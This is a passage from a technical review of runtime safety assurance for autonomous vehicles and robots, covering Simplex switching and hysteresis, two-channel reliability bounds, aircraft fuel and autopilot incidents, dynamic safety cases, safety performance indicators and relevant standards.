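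The planning error resembles the one made with redundant sensors, which can fail together from a shared cause. Staffing based on average demand is adequate only if cars need help at different times. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively, which in effect replaced thousands of separate requests for confirmation.

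This reduces the number of questions, but each car still needs a safe behaviour while it waits. A car that asks 100 m before the junction can slow down and still choose another route or a place to park, whereas one that asks at the stop line can only block the junction. An operator could also take cars out of service as the queue grows, before waiting times become too long to be safe.

### Switching back and forth

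A system whose measurements hover around a threshold may switch repeatedly between two modes, which engineers call chattering. The lorries in the platoon change their gap from 25 m to 33 m when the radio delay reaches 100 ms. If the delay fluctuates between 95 and 105 ms, they might receive a new target gap several times a second. They would keep braking and accelerating, and the drivers behind them could not predict their speed. Jäger and colleagues add that rapid switching wears out actuators.

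One remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for tightening a limit and relaxing it. The lorries could lengthen the gap at 100 ms but shorten it again only below 80 ms. Another is a minimum dwell time, such as keeping the longer gap for at least 30 seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time to make sure the fallback has stabilised the robot before the nominal controller takes over again.

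Both remedies should delay only the return to the nominal mode. If the nominal function also had to stay in control for at least 30 seconds, the fallback might come too late. Both remedies also reduce availability. When the radio delay settles at 90 ms, the lorries stay 33 m apart, although the certificate would allow 25 m.

A system can also decide on the return from how its safety margin is changing. Damare and colleagues let h stand for a safety measure that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The untrusted controller gets control back only if

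h ≥ m · η · |rate of change of h|

so that the margin would probably last for at least m more intervals. If the spare distance is 3 m and changing by 2 m/s, with checks every half second and m = 4, the rule requires 4 m and the fallback stays in control. They chose this rule by judgement and did not prove that it prevents frequent switching. A premature return would not endanger the system, because the forward rule still applies at the next check.

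Designers might try to avoid abrupt switching by blending the two controllers' commands:

u = (1 − σ) · u(nominal) + σ · u(fallback)

where σ rises from 0 to 1 as danger approaches. The result is smoother, but two safe commands can add up to a dangerous one. If the nominal function steers 10° left around a pillar and the fallback steers 10° right, an equal blend drives straight into it. Jäger and colleagues reject blending partly because such combinations are hard to verify.

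Switching to a fallback can also be dangerous. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot a choice of two fallbacks, a slow one that could recover from more positions and a faster one that usually returned to the path sooner. With half a second of prediction, the real robot strayed more than 1 m from the path in 3 of 43 interventions when both were available, and in none of 86 when it had only one. They traced these deviations to switches directly to the faster fallback. Each fallback was adequate on its own under these conditions, so testing them separately would have missed the problem.

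Even a safe fallback causes problems if the system uses it too often. The image-comparison monitor with the lower threshold would raise about 13 false alarms an hour. If each one caused a 30-second stop, the car would be stopped for six and a half minutes of every hour, and each stop would risk a collision from behind. For a monitor this unreliable, lowering the speed limit slightly is a better response than a complete handover.

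### Commands that are safe but defeat the mission

A machine can avoid every collision and still fail, for instance by entering a forbidden area or running out of fuel before it reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) extends the switching rule to such failures. It defines a mission by its required checkpoints, destination, restricted areas and remaining fuel budget. Before the vehicle carries out a high-level command, a monitor predicts the vehicle's state several steps ahead. If any predicted state is unsafe or makes the mission impossible, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback keeps the vehicle in its lane and slows it down.

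They tested this in a simple highway simulator, using faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, led into restricted areas or wasted the budget. They ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
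| Mission rules and driving safety, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The first two zeros are unsurprising, because neither method had information about the mission. The third row is a fairer comparison. That monitor checked the mission rules only against the current state, so it detected many faults and intervened constantly, but too late to complete more missions. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, where a learned controller issued the commands, the share of completed missions rose from 28% to 75% with the predictive monitor.

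When the monitor predicted four steps ahead instead of one, the share of missions completed rose from 52% to 72%, and use of the fallback fell from about 17 times per run to 5. Predicting further ahead hardly improved these results. The effect on wrongly rejected commands is less certain. The rate of wrong rejections was 1% with one step, 8% with four, 11% with six and 2% with eight. This irregular pattern may be due to small samples, since the published averages are all consistent with only six runs per setting.

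Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs that failed despite the predictive monitor. The fallback had activated in all of them, and 24 involved a driving-safety failure, often in dense traffic. They attribute most of the failures to the fallback's limited ability to recover and recommend stronger recovery control and mission replanning. The switching rule probably contributed as well. It checks whether the nominal command leads to acceptable states, but not whether the fallback can recover from those states, as Simplex requires.

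## Why the runtime safety functions can themselves fail

The lorries in the convoy follow each other at 23 m instead of 108 m because their monitors report a dry road, a certain load and a good radio link. People can die if one of those reports is wrong, if a risk model underestimates how likely a pedestrian is to step out, or if switching logic leaves the nominal function in control for one interval too long. Engineers who use such components to relax a worst-case limit have to show that the components are reliable enough for this, which a fixed limit would not require.

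### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much a simple safety mechanism can add to a complex one. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it plausible to claim it was fault-free. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

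Experiments have shown that separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so multiplying the failure probabilities of two such channels can underestimate the chance that both fail together.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple channel contains any fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. They call a channel without such a fault "perfect". Their result is

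P(both channels fail) ≤ pA × pB

where pA is the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed, and pB is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. Both channels can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one has a fault. The simple channel either has a fault or does not, whatever happens on a particular occasion. Once the two probabilities are given, its imperfection therefore says nothing about whether the complex channel will fail this time, and the probabilities can be multiplied. The product is an upper limit because the proof assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

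If pA is 1 in 10,000 and pB is 1 in 1,000, both channels fail together at most once in 10 million occasions. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the pair would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Showing pA alone would take about 30,000.

A pB of 1 in 1,000 means that if 1,000 teams built the simple channel by the same methods, about one of the channels would contain a dangerous fault. It is not the rate at which a channel fails. The evidence for the figure comes from the simplicity of the design, mathematical proof and tests without failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assigning them. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the developers then have to replace the channel.

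Engineers are also unsure of both numbers, but a related result lets them "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident in their value for pA and 90% confident in their value for pB, they can be 85% confident in the product. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

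In dynamic risk management, a short switching rule or a Boolean certificate could plausibly serve as the simple channel. A risk model could not, because its estimates are better in some situations than in others and engineers can only ask how often it is wrong.

### Needless interventions

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. For a monitor that supervises a working function, Littlewood and Rushby give the limit

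rate of needless interventions ≤ M₂ + F × P

P is the probability that the monitor has a fault of this kind, and F is how often it would intervene needlessly if it had one. If F is once in 1,000 hours and P is 1 in 1,000, the product is one needless intervention in a million hours. M₂ covers needless interventions caused by parts that the monitor shares with the function, such as sensors.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, so Littlewood and Rushby multiply the rates of missed failures and needless interventions by the harm each causes, then add the results. A needless fuel warning makes pilots run a few checks. Needless full braking on a motorway can kill, and a fleet of 10,000 cars driving ten hours a day would brake this way every ten days.

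A monitor can work exactly as specified and still intervene at the wrong moment. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls while the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The monitor's designers had assumed that so high a rate could only come from faulty data, so the monitor reset a data bus, which temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays.

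### When the monitor and the function share their perception

The product pA × pB also leaves out anything that makes both channels fail together. For a shutdown system, Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for common causes, such as a misunderstood safety requirement:

P(both channels fail) ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, based on the limits that British assessors place on such claims. In the example, C is 100 times the product, so further work on either channel would hardly improve the total.

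For a monitored function, they use a similar term, M₁, for failures in shared mechanisms. In a car, the most important shared mechanism is perception. Suppose a planner fails to react to a detected pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the monitor that checks its plans has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Both use the same list of detected objects, and perception leaves 1 pedestrian in 10,000 off that list.

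| Failures per 10 million encounters | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Planner does not react to a detected pedestrian | 1,000 | At most 1 |
| Perception misses the pedestrian | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | About 2,000 | About 1,001 |

The monitor prevents nearly all of the planner's failures but only half of all failures. When perception misses a person, the monitor treats the path as clear because its calculation, though correct, uses incomplete data. As Zheng and colleagues put it, reasoning can be formally correct about a model of the world that is physically wrong.

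Littlewood and Rushby expect that engineers can make the shared term small by suitable design. This is more plausible for an aircraft's pressure sensors than for a neural network that recognises people, and even aircraft have had such failures. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down near Learmonth in Western Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset*, a limitation in the flight control software combined with a rare fault in a unit that supplies air and motion data. That fault had occurred only three times in over 128 million hours of operation, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed it. Littlewood and Rushby note that the software that processed the sensor data had no backup of a different design.

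Giving the monitor its own lidar would shrink the shared term to the cases in which both sensors fail.

### Two aircraft incidents in 2005

ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth on autopilot on 1 August 2005. At about 38,000 feet, the crew received a low-airspeed warning and the sideslip indicator moved fully to the right. Rushby explains that the unit measuring the aircraft's motion had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart algorithm assumed at most one. The unit then produced essentially random data, and the autopilot responded with a series of wild manoeuvres.

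Rushby argues that no monitor could have checked this assumption directly, because a faulty sensor cannot always be detected. This is right in general but only partly right here. According to *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, the investigators found that the software had let the unit use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. A monitor could have checked that no such data was in use, if somebody had thought of that rule. The error had been in the original software, and testing had missed it.

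For assumptions that are hard to observe, Rushby suggests looking for behaviour that never occurred in testing. Such behaviour may be harmless, in which case he recommends recording it rather than starting a repair. In the Boeing case, he thinks the aircraft could have switched the autopilot to another source of air data.

The Airbus A340 incident had happened six months earlier, on a flight from Hong Kong to London. About 11 hours after take-off, one engine lost power, and a second began to lose power a few minutes later. The pilots opened valves between the fuel tanks, the second engine recovered, and they landed in Amsterdam on three engines. The tanks feeding the two engines had run empty while other tanks still held plenty of fuel.

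Two computers controlled fuel transfer, and whichever was healthier was in charge. The computer in charge could no longer send its outputs, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from the AAIB, the British air accident investigators, suggests that it may have kept control because the other computer had a lower health status.

A separate unit measured the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored this unit as long as it counted at least one of the fuel computers as working. The rule for using the backup therefore depended on the reported health of the computers it was backing up. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably chose this rule to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had more sensor data. A conditional certificate has the same weakness if it accepts a component's report of its own health as sufficient evidence.

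### What a monitor can enforce

In the A340, something that should have happened did not. Monitors are poorly suited to this kind of failure because they can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. For example, a monitor can enforce "the gap never falls below 23 m" because it can detect when the gap is about to fall below that value and act in time.

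A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the pumps eventually transfer fuel". A monitor can never establish a violation of this property, because however long the pumps have been idle, they might still start later. Rushby's remedy is to add a deadline. "The pumps run at least once per hour" is a safety property, because an hour without pumping is an observable bad event. Similarly, engineers could require a shuttle in a crowd to start moving or call for help within two minutes.

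The deadline must leave enough time to respond without causing frequent false alarms. The monitor also has to observe the right quantity. In the A340, checking that the pumps were running would have revealed the failure, but checking only that the computer was issuing pump commands would not. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, because an unusual distribution appears long before an engine's tank is empty and is unlikely to cause false alarms.

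They recommend taking such properties from the safety case instead of the software's detailed requirements. Safety-critical software usually meets its detailed requirements, and the mistakes are often in the requirements themselves. But a monitor cannot check every property in a safety case. Zheng and colleagues point out that some depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and others take too long to evaluate.

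### How much the last layer may adapt

Schneider and colleagues make a conventionally developed last layer responsible for safety and put outer layers in front of it that may use learned models and complex risk estimates. The outer layers should work well enough that the last layer hardly ever has to act. Aviation guidelines already allow a similar division, in which a function developed to a medium level of assurance can meet the highest level if its monitor meets that level.

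LOPAAS (Layers of Protection Architecture for Autonomous Systems), a joint project between Fraunhofer and the University of York, is named after this idea. It ended in June 2024 with a reference architecture, but Fraunhofer IESE's announcement of the result included no performance measurements.

The performance gained from the layers depends on the limits in the last one. If the last layer of the lorry convoy enforces the worst-case gap of 108 m, the lorries cannot drive 23 m apart, however good the outer layers are. The outer layers can then only make the ride smoother and add caution in situations the fixed rule does not cover, for instance by slowing down for a hidden truck.

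A fixed rule restricts a machine less when it uses quantities the machine can measure reliably. The rule for the factory robot always assumes the person walks at 1.6 m/s, but the arm can keep working nearby because the system measures distance and the arm's speed. Much of the gain is therefore available without changing any worst-case parameter.

Mario Trapp argues in Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* that the last safety layer in road vehicles has to adapt. He compares Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that uses fixed values to a light barrier that stops a machine when someone reaches in, and he wants the braking values in RSS to change with the road surface. If they were set for snow, the vehicle would often brake needlessly on dry roads and endanger the vehicles behind it.

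If the last layer changes its limits when the road is dry, it depends on the monitor that detects a dry road. That monitor is sometimes wrong, so engineers can no longer claim that the whole layer may be perfect. Trapp himself warns that the more responsibility engineers shift to the system, the less likely they are to be able to assure its safety.

A last layer with a few approved limits seems a reasonable compromise. It would assume the worst case by default and relax that assumption only when two different kinds of evidence agree, such as a rain sensor and a measurement of tyre grip. The outer layers could tighten its limits but never loosen them. This would still fail on black ice if the rain sensor detects no rain and the grip measurement comes from the dry road just before the ice. For the lorries, the evidence would also have to cover load, brakes and the radio link, so the 23 m gap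 may still not be justified even where a smaller reduction is.

### Verifying a system that changes itself

An adaptive system has to be safe in each configuration and while it switches between them. A system of five components, each with three levels of quality, has 243 configurations and 243 × 242 = 58,806 possible switches. If only one component may change at a time, and only by one level, 1,620 switches remain. Rules that restrict switching make verification much easier, but they slow the response when several components fail at once.

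The order of the changes matters too. When Trapp's car replaces its yaw-rate sensor with a less accurate estimate, the steering control needs gentler settings. If the car switches to the estimate before changing the settings, the control may briefly overreact. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work that also analyses such sequences. The delivery robot's trouble when switching to its faster fallback showed why this analysis is necessary.

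For numerical limits, engineers have to prove at design time which values are safe in which situations. Suppose they allow braking values from 3 to 7 m/s² for the follower and from 4 to 8 m/s² for the leader. These ranges exclude an absurd value such as 70, but they allow 6 when the lorry can only manage 4. They also allow 7 for the follower with 5 for the leader, although the RSS calculation is not always valid when the follower brakes harder than the leader. The proof therefore has to cover combinations of values and the evidence used to select them. Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold set from tests is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

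The timing must also be proven. Suppose the convoy drives from a dry road onto a wet one. The monitor checks the surface once a second and waits for two wet readings, and the control software needs another 0.2 seconds, so up to 2.2 seconds pass before the follower responds. On the wet road, the lorries need a 39 m gap at 25 m/s but are 23 m apart. If the follower then slows at 1 m/s², it takes another 1.7 seconds until the gap is sufficient for its lower speed.

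The convoy is therefore unprotected for about four seconds. If this happens once in ten hours, and the leader brakes fully once in 10,000 hours, the two coincide about once in 90 million hours. If each coincidence causes a collision, that is 11 times a limit of one collision in a billion hours. The estimate may be too low, because drivers might brake hard more often just as the road becomes wet.

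Attacks on runtime data are harder to express as a probability, because an attacker can choose the worst moment and falsify several sources at once. If a false message gives the leader's hardest braking as 6 m/s² instead of 8, the calculated gap shrinks from 23 m to 10 m. Engineers can block this attack by having the follower ignore any value below 8 m/s², but the follower then keeps an unnecessarily long gap behind leaders that actually brake more weakly. An attacker who jams the radio would force convoys back to their longest gap, which is safe but disrupts traffic. Other attacks don't need access to the vehicle's data links. Schneider and colleagues mention attacks on traffic-sign recognition, in which the recognition network misreads a manipulated sign.

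| What goes wrong | With fixed design-time limits | With limits adjusted at runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions are worse than usual | The limits cover them, up to the assumed worst case | The limits are too loose if a monitor misses the change |
| Conditions are better than usual | The machine is needlessly slow | The machine gains performance, if the evidence is right |
| A hazard that nobody foresaw | No specific protection, though a large margin may help | No monitor for it, and a smaller margin |
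| Perception misses a person | The function fails, and so does any safeguard that uses the same data | The same, and the risk estimate is also too low |
| A safeguard acts needlessly | Often, if its fixed limit is too cautious | When a monitor, risk model or switching rule is wrong |
| A component degrades | Planned redundancy or a stop, if the system detects it | The system may choose a wrong configuration or switch unsafely |
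| Information arrives late | The limits stay the same | The old limits apply until the update takes effect |
| Someone falsifies data | The function may act wrongly within its limits | The limits themselves may become unsafe |

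## Safety cases and approval when evidence arrives after deployment

The convoy's 23 m gap is safe only if the lorries' recorded loads are almost never badly wrong. A single lorry doesn't produce enough data to show how often such errors occur, but its manufacturer can find out by comparing the records of many thousands of trips with measured weights. If the errors are too common, the manufacturer has to revise the safety case, and probably the limits that depend on it, while the lorries are already on the road.

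### Seconds for the vehicle, months for the safety case

A following lorry can lengthen its gap within a second or two of a radio fault. But its engineers may need months to discover that the fault keeps occurring near the same bridge, change the rule, test the change and get it approved. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) connects the two processes by having a monitor trigger both an immediate safety reaction and a redesign when it detects that the system may have met an unknown hazard.

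Some responses fall between these timescales. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team examines every emergency stop in the customer fleet around the clock. If stops cluster unexpectedly in one area, criteria set in advance determine when to shut the system down there. The team is needed because developers may have overlooked a dangerous situation and because traffic may change after release, possibly in response to the automated cars. BMW reports that its own system is operating within expected norms but gives no figures.

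*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the term "dynamic safety case" for a safety case that engineers keep up to date in this way. The engineers identify the doubtful parts of the argument, monitor them, analyse the data and respond by changing the system or the argument. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that arguments should not need frequent updates, and that an argument needing one after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. That standard is harsh for a machine whose surroundings change, but the danger behind it is real, because every convoy on the road relies on a false claim about load records until the manufacturer corrects it.

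Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) still describe practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work alongside people.

### One claim, one indicator, one threshold

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect possible violations of their safety claims, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety case, and a breach of the threshold is evidence against that claim.

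For the convoy, one claim could be that the recorded load is ten tonnes too low on at most one trip in 100,000. The indicator is the share of trips on which scales built into the road detect such an error, and the threshold is 1 in 100,000. If 1,000 lorries each make two trips a day and cross a scale on each trip, they complete 300,000 trips in 150 days. If the scales detect no such error in that time, the manufacturer could be 95% confident in the claim. To demonstrate the permitted rate of one collision in a billion hours directly, the same lorries would have to drive in convoy ten hours a day for over 800 years without a collision.

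The load indicator is a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, while accident counts are lagging indicators. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, recommend using both kinds, but as separate claims, because their data arrive at different rates and the same evidence might otherwise be counted twice.

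A threshold also needs an exposure, the amount of operation over which engineers count events. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer itself along the runway. The paper's indicator allows at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations.

Chance has a large effect on an indicator for such a rare event. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, the aircraft will still exceed the limit in about 26% of periods of a million operations. If the true rate is twice as high, it will stay within the limit in about 41% of them. Engineers therefore learn little from a single breach or clean period, and need indicators for more frequent events, such as failures to switch off the neural network when its position estimate is unreliable.

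### Deciding what to monitor

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) use the safety case to decide what to monitor, rather than monitoring whatever data happens to be available, as engineers often do. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, they ask what could defeat it during operation. They then specify how to detect this and at what point somebody has to act. The table shows part of their analysis for a car's object detector.

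| Claim | Possible challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road than in tests | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases cover the operating conditions | The cars meet other conditions | Light, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the test data |
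| The test platform represents the real car | Somebody has modified the car | Change reports | Notice of a modification |
| Sound development ensures that the detector can meet its requirement | Somebody has changed the software | Software version | The car runs an unapproved version |

The first trigger is stricter than the safety requirement. The detector beat the requirement comfortably in tests, so it still meets it at 10% above the test rate. A breach of this trigger shows that the test results no longer describe the fleet, and leaves time to find out why.

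The distance over which the engineers count misses also affects how often chance alone sets off the trigger. If tests produced 20 misses per 1,000 miles, the trigger is anything above 22, and a fleet whose performance had not changed would exceed that in about 28% of 1,000-mile periods. Over 100,000 miles, the expected number is 2,000 and the trigger is 2,200, which the same fleet would almost never exceed. A fleet of 1,000 cars can drive 100,000 miles in a day, but a pilot fleet of ten would need more than three months.

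Someone also has to count the pedestrians the car failed to detect, because the car cannot do so itself. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators*, suggest monitoring indirect indicators instead, such as the neural network's uncertainty, the weather and the car's speed. Reviewing a random sample of recordings with a second sensor would be slower but would test the safety claim more directly.

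After a trigger, the responsible organisation has to work out which parts of the safety case are affected. It can then rebut the challenge or act on it, for instance by lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain areas or taking the fleet off the road. In Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's examples of a rebuttal, the organisation argues either that no significant incidents have occurred or that other sensors are making up for the weak one. The second argument is much better if there is evidence for it, because a lack of incidents proves little when the feared event is rare.

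The method gives each monitor a documented purpose, and a reviewer can check whether any claim lacks a monitor. Like any monitoring, it covers only the challenges that people foresee, though they can add monitors later during regular reviews of the safety case.

### Turning counts into confidence

A breached indicator normally leads to a review by people. Herd and Heinemann, who work at Fraunhofer IKS, instead have software recalculate the confidence in a claim after every short period of operation. They use subjective logic, which divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for the claim and s against it,

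belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

so the three always add up to 1. Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before release, it detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001 in the claim that it performs well enough. Uncertainty this low covers only the number of observations. The researchers therefore added some more, because the test images may not represent real roads.

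During operation, a monitor examines windows of ten camera frames. A frame counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The software first adds the window's evidence to the earlier evidence. It then penalizes violations by moving some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the window's disbelief.

The table applies this to the test results but leaves out the added uncertainty. It assumes that the share of belief moved equals the window's disbelief, which is 1/12 when one frame in ten is bad.

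| Window of ten frames | Belief if the software only adds the counts | Belief after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No bad frames | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| One bad frame | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| Five bad frames | 0.954 | 0.556 |

Adding the counts is ordinary Bayesian updating, and after 2,440 observations, five bad frames hardly change the result. That is correct if the network's error rate is constant, but if snow has just started to fall, most of the earlier observations are no longer relevant. Herd and Heinemann chose the penalty so that the number changes at once, and they say that it is not a Bayesian result.

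The belief takes a long time to recover from the penalty. In the example with one bad frame, restoring the earlier belief would take about 4,400 clean frames, or about seven minutes at ten frames a second. The number required grows with the amount of evidence already collected. After a million observations, recovery from the same bad frame would take about 50 hours. If a network kept producing one bad frame an hour, the belief would sink towards zero even though the network had not become any worse. Discounting old evidence therefore seems necessary. Herd and Heinemann suggest this for indicators that update rarely, but it would help here as well.

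### What the traffic-cone simulation showed

The researchers ran the method in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, cones hid each other and the network missed several. Belief in the claim fell, then slowly recovered. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short drive at night left more uncertainty because it supplied too little evidence.

These results confirm that the calculation behaves as intended, but the study did not compare belief with later failures, so they do not show that the network was safer when belief was higher. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on a real road does not have.

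The rule for counting frames also treats a frame without any cones as a success, which is a further weakness. Ten minutes on an open road at ten frames a second would add 6,000 observations in favour of the claim, more than twice as many as the original test contained. A frame also counts as a success if the network detects only three of four cones, or 75%, although the claim rests on a test result of nearly 96%. Counting individual cones, as the researchers did before release, would avoid both problems.

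The method also assumes that windows are independent. If a lorry hides half of the cones for 30 seconds, it affects 30 successive windows, and the software applies 30 penalties for one event. A clean drive past one well-lit construction site is likewise closer to one observation than to 30. Herd and Heinemann plan to model this dependence in future work. A simpler step would be to count each construction site once.

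### Two other ways to keep a safety case current

Denney and Pai also use Bayesian updating, but apply it to each barrier in a bow-tie diagram. Suppose engineers expected an aircraft's emergency braking to fail once in 100 uses, and gave this estimate the weight of 100 observed uses. If the brake then fails three times in the next 100 uses, the estimate rises to 4 in 200, or 2%. With the other barriers unchanged, the risk of leaving the runway by that path in the diagram doubles, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

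The Bayesian method estimates risk in a form that engineers can compare with the approved level. A belief of 0.876 in a claim about cone detection can't be compared in this way, because the penalty is partly a decision about how strongly to react. Herd and Heinemann regard the two methods as complementary. It would probably be clearest to use the Bayesian estimate for risk and a separate alarm for sudden violations, so that nobody mistakes the alarm for a probability.

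*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* addresses a different problem, which is that engineers update most safety cases by hand. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store, slowing down above one dose rate and stopping above a higher one. One program checks that the robot always changes mode correctly, and another calculates probabilities, such as the robot's chance of entering a forbidden zone. When engineers change a probabilistic requirement, a plug-in repeats the calculation and rewrites the matching part of the safety argument.

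The researchers have built only this design-time part. They plan to add monitors that reopen a claim when its confidence drops below a limit such as 0.95, and labels that show engineers how much work it takes to renew each piece of evidence. With that limit and Herd and Heinemann's penalty, a single bad frame would reopen the cone-detection claim. The automatic calculation also depends on the figures people enter. If radiation spikes are more common in the store than in the model, repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer until somebody corrects the model.

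### Whether a clean record should raise confidence

A long period without accidents should raise confidence, but often by very little. For example, engineers might think their system equally likely to cause one fatal accident per billion hours, as the safety case claims, or 100 per billion hours. A million hours without a fatal accident would then raise the probability that the claim is right from 50% to only 52%. That probability would reach 73% after ten million hours and 95% after 30 million.

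Subjective logic can hide this. If each of the million hours counts as one success, subjective logic gives a belief of 0.999998, which looks nearly certain. But the remaining uncertainty of two in a million is 2,000 times the permitted accident rate.

Hours are also often the wrong unit for measuring evidence. An hour in which the leading lorry never brakes hard does not test the convoy's following distance. If the leading lorry brakes fully once every 10,000 hours, ten million hours of convoy driving contain about 1,000 tests. If the lorries pass all of them, the engineers can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of full brakings end in a collision, but the design allows only 0.001%. A summer without collisions also provides no evidence about how safely the convoy brakes on ice.

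Denney and Pai raise a more serious concern, which they call practical drift. An airport that wants to use its runway more efficiently might let the aircraft stray slightly further from the centre line in good weather. Nothing goes wrong, so people regard the wider limit as safe and relax another one. Each step seems harmless, but together the steps use up the safety margin, and the absence of incidents hides the increase in risk.

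They direct this criticism explicitly at approaches that trade safety margins against performance at runtime instead of designing for the worst case, so it applies to dynamic risk management. The defence is that engineers approve the relaxed limits beforehand, with evidence for each one, whereas drift happens without anybody deciding on it. This is convincing as long as the rules stay fixed. If an operator used the growing confidence from a clean record to loosen the rules, the system would drift as Denney and Pai describe. New evidence should be able to tighten a limit automatically, but people should review the case before loosening one.

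### What standards and law accept

The main standards and regulations for autonomous vehicles and machines differ in how far they allow a manufacturer to relax a worst-case limit at runtime, but none requires it.

UL 4600 leaves manufacturers the most freedom. It requires a convincing safety case and SPIs to keep checking it, but does not prescribe following distances or speeds. A manufacturer can therefore justify a limit that changes with the road surface, provided an assessor accepts the evidence. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for the safety of automated driving, and VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a German set of rules for autonomous systems, are also voluntary. A manufacturer that follows them must still justify a relaxed limit.

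ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, largely does not address the question. Werling and colleagues explain that it assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into requirements for the AI component. Whether those requirements may vary with the situation is decided earlier, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to Fraunhofer IESE, results from the LOPAAS project contributed to ISO/PAS 8800, but this does not amount to approval of dynamic risk management. The even narrower DIN SPEC 92005 helps engineers express how uncertain a machine-learning result is, but does not specify what a vehicle may do with that information.

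UN Regulation No. 157, under which countries approve systems such as BMW's, is stricter. It requires a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front, which rises to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, or about 27 m. With the lorries' good runtime values, the RSS formula would allow about 13 m at that speed. The car may keep a longer gap in bad weather, but it may not use runtime evidence to justify a shorter one. The regulation also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. The more general UN regulation on automated driving systems relies more heavily on a safety case, along with duties to monitor vehicles in service and report problems. That seems to leave more room for limits that depend on the situation, but the monitoring is meant to find unsafe behaviour and does not by itself justify a looser limit.

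The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers products such as factory robots. Under the regulation, machinery with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. A robot can adjust its speed within the range the manufacturer's risk assessment covers, but cannot extend that range itself. Standards for industrial robots already include this kind of limit, since the required distance to a person may depend on the arm's measured speed.

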